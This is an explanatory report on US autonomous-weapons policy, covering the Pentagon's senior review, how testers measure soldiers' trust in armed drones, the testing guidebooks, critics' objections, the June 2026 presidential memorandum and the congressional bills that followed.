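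The day before Shyu spoke, Deputy Secretary Hicks had announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon was thus committing itself to buying these systems when it was only starting to work out how to measure trust in them. In April 2024, *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, from the centre's hosts at Carnegie Mellon University, said there were still "no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems". By then, the revised directive on autonomous weapons had been in force for 15 months.

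Measuring calibrated trust means comparing how much people rely on a machine with how reliable it is. Suppose the drone proposes 100 targets and is right about 80. One operator approves 95 of them, including 17 of the 20 mistakes, and so trusts the drone too much. A second approves only 50, including two mistakes, and rejects 32 genuine trucks. A third approves 80, which matches the drone's overall reliability, but if she chose at random she would approve about 16 mistakes and reject about 16 genuine trucks. So besides the overall approval rate, testers need to know whether operators rely on the drone in the conditions where it does well and check it where it does badly.

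A tester can count an operator's approvals but can't tell from the count why she gave them. She may trust the drone, be tired, or be following orders. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) urged testers to consider how people come to trust a system as well as the technical qualities that make it trustworthy. Kristen Alexander was then an official in the operational test director's office, which suggests that interest in the question extended beyond Shyu's staff.

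The centre assigned an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey to measure soldiers' trust in armed drones and armed four-legged robots. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with those expected in 2030 and 2040 |
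| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled drones, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and robot while researchers measured performance and reliance |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Tried companies' systems over three weeks, by day and night, with simulated munitions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used networked sensors and weapons in platoon exercises |
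| Live fire | 24 | 18 used a drone that dropped training rounds; 6 used an armed four-legged robot |

The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because researchers had developed the existing ones mainly with civilians and inexperienced service members. It asked soldiers to choose between AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as giving covering fire, staying hidden and avoiding friendly fire. In the live-fire event, the researchers divided the drone's users into three groups and varied how well the drone performed for each. This tests calibration directly, because soldiers who saw the drone succeed more often should have trusted it more. The exercise ended when all three drones broke. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users aligned its sights and finished a round of practice.

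The questionnaire did not work as intended. Mezzacappa and colleagues ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. They found four groups, which did not form the pattern they would expect if the questions all measured trust. The first concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, the second its negligence or danger, and the third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust but ran in the opposite direction from what they expected. They concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blamed confusing questions that asked two things at once.

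The researchers were right to publish this, and a first questionnaire often needs repair. But in 2025 a reviewer could not yet have used it to find out whether a crew's trust in a new weapon was calibrated. The recordings and the reliance data from the virtual environment may prove more useful than the survey, but the researchers were still processing the data and counting on future funding to finish interpreting them.

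Other work dealt with earlier stages of development. *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025) gives developers practical advice on choosing and preparing data. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) provides checklists for judging how rigorous a programme's detailed AI requirements are and how much they will improve the system's trustworthiness. Such checks are cheap and can catch a bad plan before anyone builds the system. They cannot show whether a finished drone recognises trucks at dusk, so trials are still needed.

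### The guidebooks and the money for testing

The Pentagon had known for years that autonomous systems would need new tests. Its developmental testing office, which reported to Shyu, held workshops on the subject in 2015, 2019 and 2022 and planned to publish a guidebook in 2024, according to *Autonomous Systems*, published by the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name). The office finished the guidebook in September 2025, eight months after Shyu left. A companion guidebook on AI-enabled systems is dated February 2025. Shyu's office had therefore started to turn "evidence-based AI-assurance" into instructions for testers, but the services had neither document while she was reviewing weapons.

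The later document, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers military systems that act physically without continuous human control. It describes how responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester when no one is operating the system. It also warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often vague, inconsistent or untestable. For example, a tester cannot measure whether a system meets a requirement to "avoid civilians" until someone specifies the distance, the conditions and the acceptable failure rate.

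Several of the recommended methods respond to the problems that the dogfighting program and the truck-finding drone illustrate:

- Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real equipment, people in simulators and fully simulated forces. Testers can fly one real drone among a hundred simulated vehicles, then check whether it behaves as it did in the simulator.
- Cognitive instrumentation records what the system perceives and decides as well as what it does. If the drone attacks a tractor, testers can see whether it misidentified the tractor or identified it correctly and chose badly.
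- Runtime assurance adds a simpler monitor that takes over when the main system leaves safe limits. Engineers may be able to verify the monitor thoroughly even though they cannot do so for the learned model.
- Continuous testing repeats trials as developers change the software.

None of these removes the need to judge how much evidence is enough. Runtime assurance works well for a limit such as "stay inside this area", which a monitor can check from the drone's position. It helps far less with "attack only enemy trucks", because the monitor would itself need to recognise enemy trucks reliably, which is the original problem.

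The guidebook recommends practices to testers but does not bind the services, so it could not substitute for the minimum thresholds of risk and reliability that the directive called for. In it, the Department of Defense also acknowledges that models and measures for teams of people and autonomous machines are "not yet comprehensive or mature". Sablon had hoped her centre would produce standards in this area. The earlier guidebook leaves other topics to later editions, including generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning. The department describes reinforcement learning as a technique for making a sequence of choices in a changing and perhaps hostile environment, which is what a program faces in a dogfight.

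The guidebooks deal mainly with developmental testing. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the budget of the operational test director's office by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the bill that the Senate committee approved in June would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt.

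## Has the review worked? Its record, its critics and the 2026 order to rewrite it

It is hard to tell whether Shyu ever used her vote on autonomous weapons in the two years she held it, because the Pentagon has disclosed very little about the senior review.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. By then the first directive had been in force for more than six years. In 2022 Gregory Allen wrote for CSIS that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the review.

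Officials became less direct after the new directive took effect. Five days after its release, one official told advocacy groups that he could not comment on individual weapons, Human Rights Watch reported, but he said the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons needed the review.

The question came up again in November 2023 because of Replicator. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) expected the programme to speed up decisions on which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including in weapons. He wrote that it was unclear whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, and a spokeswoman would not say.

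Replicator did not necessarily create work for the reviewers, because the Pentagon could buy thousands of drones without submitting any to Shyu for review if they attacked only targets an operator had picked. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot, told Bajak that the department's AI was helping people and that none of it was "running around on its own".

By March 2026, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Three months later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it had applied the directive. None of these accounts names a weapon that Shyu approved or rejected, or shows that a request ever reached her.

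Congress may know more, because it has added a reporting duty in each of three annual defence policy acts (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

| Defence act | What the Pentagon must tell the defence committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons for it | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved, not approved, exempted by waiver or still has under review | Every year, from 31 December 2025 to 31 December 2029 |
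| Fiscal 2026 | Any waiver of the directive, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

The first annual report was due eleven months after Shyu left, but it could cover her term. Congress let the defence secretary decide which earlier periods were relevant, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. Congress also allowed a classified annex, so the committees could learn of a decision by Shyu without it being made public.

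### Why no one seems to have applied

Allen called the lack of applications "perhaps the strongest proof" of how rigorous the review was. Under the 2012 directive, a service had to satisfy three senior officials that its weapon met 11 extra requirements, each needing considerable evidence. A programme manager could plausibly have looked at that list and chosen a different weapon.

But a review with no applicants has never approved or rejected a weapon. At most, the lack of applications shows that the review put people off, and Allen's article for CSIS suggests that some of them had misunderstood the policy. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said he thought the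 same was true of lethal attacks on people. Both were wrong, and Pelini's mistake is the more striking because, as Allen pointed out, the directive expressly exempted some of the counter-drone uses he thought it forbade.

The misunderstanding seems to have been common. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the department believed autonomous weapons were prohibited. Lawfare also describes a widespread misperception, inside and outside the department, that the directive banned certain kinds of weapon. An officer who believes a weapon is illegal will not propose it, however easy the review is.

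Exemptions could also explain the 2019 statement. The spokesperson said that no weapon had been *required* to undergo the review, so weapons with a good deal of autonomy could have been exempt. Ship defences that shoot down missiles are an obvious example.

Secrecy does not explain 2019 well, since the spokesperson answered the question, but it could explain the silence since 2023. The change from "none" to "no comment" may mean that the first applications had arrived, or only that officials had become more careful.

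To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how many weapons the services had judged exempt and how many proposals they had dropped before applying. Under the 2023 directive, the services must document their exemption decisions, so some of this evidence should exist. The annual report to Congress might not include it, because the report is only required to list weapons that reached the reviewers or received a waiver. Misunderstanding is the best-documented explanation for the years before 2023, although the others could also have contributed. The public evidence on Shyu's two years with a vote is too limited to favour any explanation.

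### The definitions

Exemptions depend on definitions, and Noah Tan argued in Just Security in July 2026 that the definitions need an update but not an overhaul. He pointed out that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous only because of policy, though they could technically act autonomously.

Suppose a loitering munition carries software that can find a tank, choose it and attack. The Army's manual tells crews to pick every target themselves, and the Army has approved no other way of using the weapon. The munition then counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need the senior review, because the definition depends on what the weapon is *intended* to do. If a commander under pressure later changes the rule, the same munition becomes an autonomous weapon. The directive requires a weapon to be reassessed when its use changes in this way, but someone has to notice the change and report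 it.

An alternative is to classify weapons by what they can do. The review would then cover the munition, but it might also cover many ordinary homing missiles, which steer towards any suitable object their seekers find. Classifying weapons by intended use excludes those missiles, which the review was not meant for, but it also means that whether three senior officials review a weapon can depend on a sentence in a manual.

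### Human Rights Watch's objections

Human Rights Watch considers the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the risks and objects in particular to the waiver for "urgent military need". A waiver is most tempting in a war, when crews are likely to use a new weapon soon and in conditions its testers did not foresee. A defender can reply that the waiver removes only the senior approval, not the duty to test, and that the Pentagon must now explain each waiver to Congress. Basumallik and colleagues recommend that Congress also require an update when a waiver lasts longer than the Pentagon predicted. Otherwise, a temporary exception could last for years without further scrutiny.

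The group also complains that the directive leaves unclear what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is and who determines it. The government wrote in a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that the right level differs between weapons, missions and even functions of the same weapon. That is a good reason not to set one level for everything. A sailor supervising a gun against incoming missiles has seconds to act, while an officer sending a munition over a town may have an hour to consider who lives there.

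Courts give flexible legal terms such as "reasonable" much of their meaning through published decisions. The senior review has no published decisions, so an engineer can't look up an earlier case to learn how much judgment the reviewers expect from the crew of a tank-hunting munition, and a critic who suspects that they expect too little can't check. Granting Human Rights Watch's request for transparency would therefore go some way towards meeting its complaint about vagueness, even if the wording stayed the same.

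A third objection concerns the definition of an unintended engagement. In 2012 it meant force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, and since 2023 it has meant force "against" them. Suppose a drone hits the ammunition truck its crew intended to hit, and the blast also cuts a village's water supply. The old wording covers the water supply, but the new wording arguably does not, because the drone used force against the truck. The official who briefed advocacy groups said the aim was to broaden the term, and it does now cover a shot at an ambulance that misses and does no damage. Reviewers must still consider side effects like the loss of the water supply before development.

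Human Rights Watch wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any weapon that selects and engages targets without meaningful human control. The Pentagon's directive permits both if the reviewers approve, so neither better wording nor a perfectly run review would settle the whole dispute.

### The presidential order of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to issue the update and told him to review the directive every year instead of every ten years. Reviewing the directive every year would help it keep up with AI, but a weapon that takes four years to develop could then face different rules at its second review than at its first.

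According to Arms Control Today, the order followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In his memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company could disable or restrict an AI system that the armed forces depend on, and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

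Alongside the push for speed, Trump required testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI systems, and said that they must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Two of the White House definitions matter for weapons:

- Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is a demanding idea, since a drone trained over desert would also have to perform over snow. But the memorandum does not specify the level.
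- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who watches a drone destroy the wrong truck and then recalls it has arguably met this definition.

The directive's phrase about human judgment over the use of force is vaguer than the definition of controllability, but it covers the decision to attack as well as what happens afterwards. Trump did not ask the Pentagon to replace the phrase with that definition. Doing so would make it easier to test whether a weapon complies, but also easier for a dangerous weapon to comply.

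He also ordered the Director of National Intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to produce within 120 days standard methods for testing national security AI. The research under secretary does not appear in that instruction, although the 2023 directive made the post responsible for new ways to test autonomy in weapons. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

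Michael Horowitz, who ran the 2023 revision, saw "a lot more continuity here than change" once he looked past the rhetoric, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. He noted that the Pentagon had already announced an update to the directive, and thought it sensible to adapt policy as the technology changes. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, also saw no dramatic change. He thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper sweeping overhaul, and warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

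Both men were judging the memorandum, since the new directive did not yet exist. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen urged Congress to write the revised weapons rules into law once the Pentagon had issued them.

The testing requirements might not carry as much weight as the demand for speed. In January Hegseth said in a speech that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", or systems that do not behave quite as intended. He came close to saying what he would do if the evidence for a system arrived late, which Shyu had never said. In October GAO published a survey of officials working on 10 military AI projects, some of which identify targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that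 four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and the principles come from a non-binding memo, so it does not measure compliance with the autonomous weapons directive. But the directive also relies on monitoring after fielding, and a clause requiring it may achieve little if officials working on a project do not know whether it will happen.

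### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, sent Hegseth a letter with six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. Gallego (2026) worried about any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He sent a copy of the letter to Emil Michael, Shyu's successor.

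Most critics of autonomous weapons worry about accidents. Gallego added that an enemy might cause one on purpose. American forces depend on allies for bases and for permission to fly over their territory, and an ally might withdraw both after an American weapon killed its civilians. An enemy who had found a flaw in a drone's target recogniser could try to bring this about, for example by putting markings on a local bus that the drone mistakes for those of a military truck. Testers would miss the flaw however many trials they ran with ordinary buses. They would have to try to fool the drone themselves, which takes time and is easy to cut when a deadline is close.

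He asked about friendly fire, enemy manipulation, safeguards for civilians in host countries and what the Pentagon had told its allies. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon organisation, had dedicated staff to address civilian harm as weapons were developed, tested and fielded. He did not ask how often the Pentagon had used the senior review or what the reviewers had decided.

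### The bills in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee was meanwhile trying to make the review harder to rewrite quickly. On 10 June it approved a draft defence policy act for fiscal 2027 that would make the existing review process law, Arms Control Today reported. The Republican majority accepted the language, which largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two senior Democrats, Coons and Reed. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

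The draft defines "appropriate levels of human judgment" in more detail. An operator must be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or stop it, and a fail-safe must allow manual control. The weapon must also record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Those records would help investigators after a mistake, although a learned model's "logic" may be only a confidence score and the image that produced it.

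The committee also wants a central database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are valuable because they are likely to be more common than disasters and can reveal the same fault earlier. If a drone locks on to an ambulance and its operator cancels the attack, no one is hurt, but without such a database other units may never hear of it. The database would be much more useful if it also recorded how often crews used each weapon, because five mistaken locks in 50 flights suggest a much higher error rate than five in 5,000.

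The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require an updated policy within a year, including procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate draft is far more detailed but does not directly address the existing waiver, so it is uncertain whether the Deputy Secretary could still set the review aside. They suggest that if Congress chooses detailed rules, it could let them expire after a year or two so that it has to revisit them. As of July 2026 the two chambers were still negotiating, and the final text could differ substantially from both drafts.

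### After the September deadline

Hegseth's 90-day deadline fell on about 3 September 2026. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article published in the Washington Examiner that week, still treated the update as yet to come. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision without releasing it publicly. If it did issue one, the fiscal 2024 act would still require it to explain the changes to the defence committees within 30 days.

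The 2023 directive is therefore the latest public text. Under it, Michael has the same vote Shyu had, before formal development but not before fielding. An unpublished revision could have kept, moved or abolished that vote.

Hegseth has also been reorganising the offices that develop and use these weapons. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that in July he ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems. In September he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo two months later set deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

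Neither change by itself alters who votes in the senior review, but either could affect which weapons reach it, because under the 2023 directive the service that wants a weapon first decides whether an exemption applies. If the new manager or the new command takes over a drone programme, that decision may pass to an organisation whose purpose is to provide or use unmanned systems. The Army, Navy and Air Force already have a similar interest in getting their own weapons approved, but one office could then be deciding for many more weapons.
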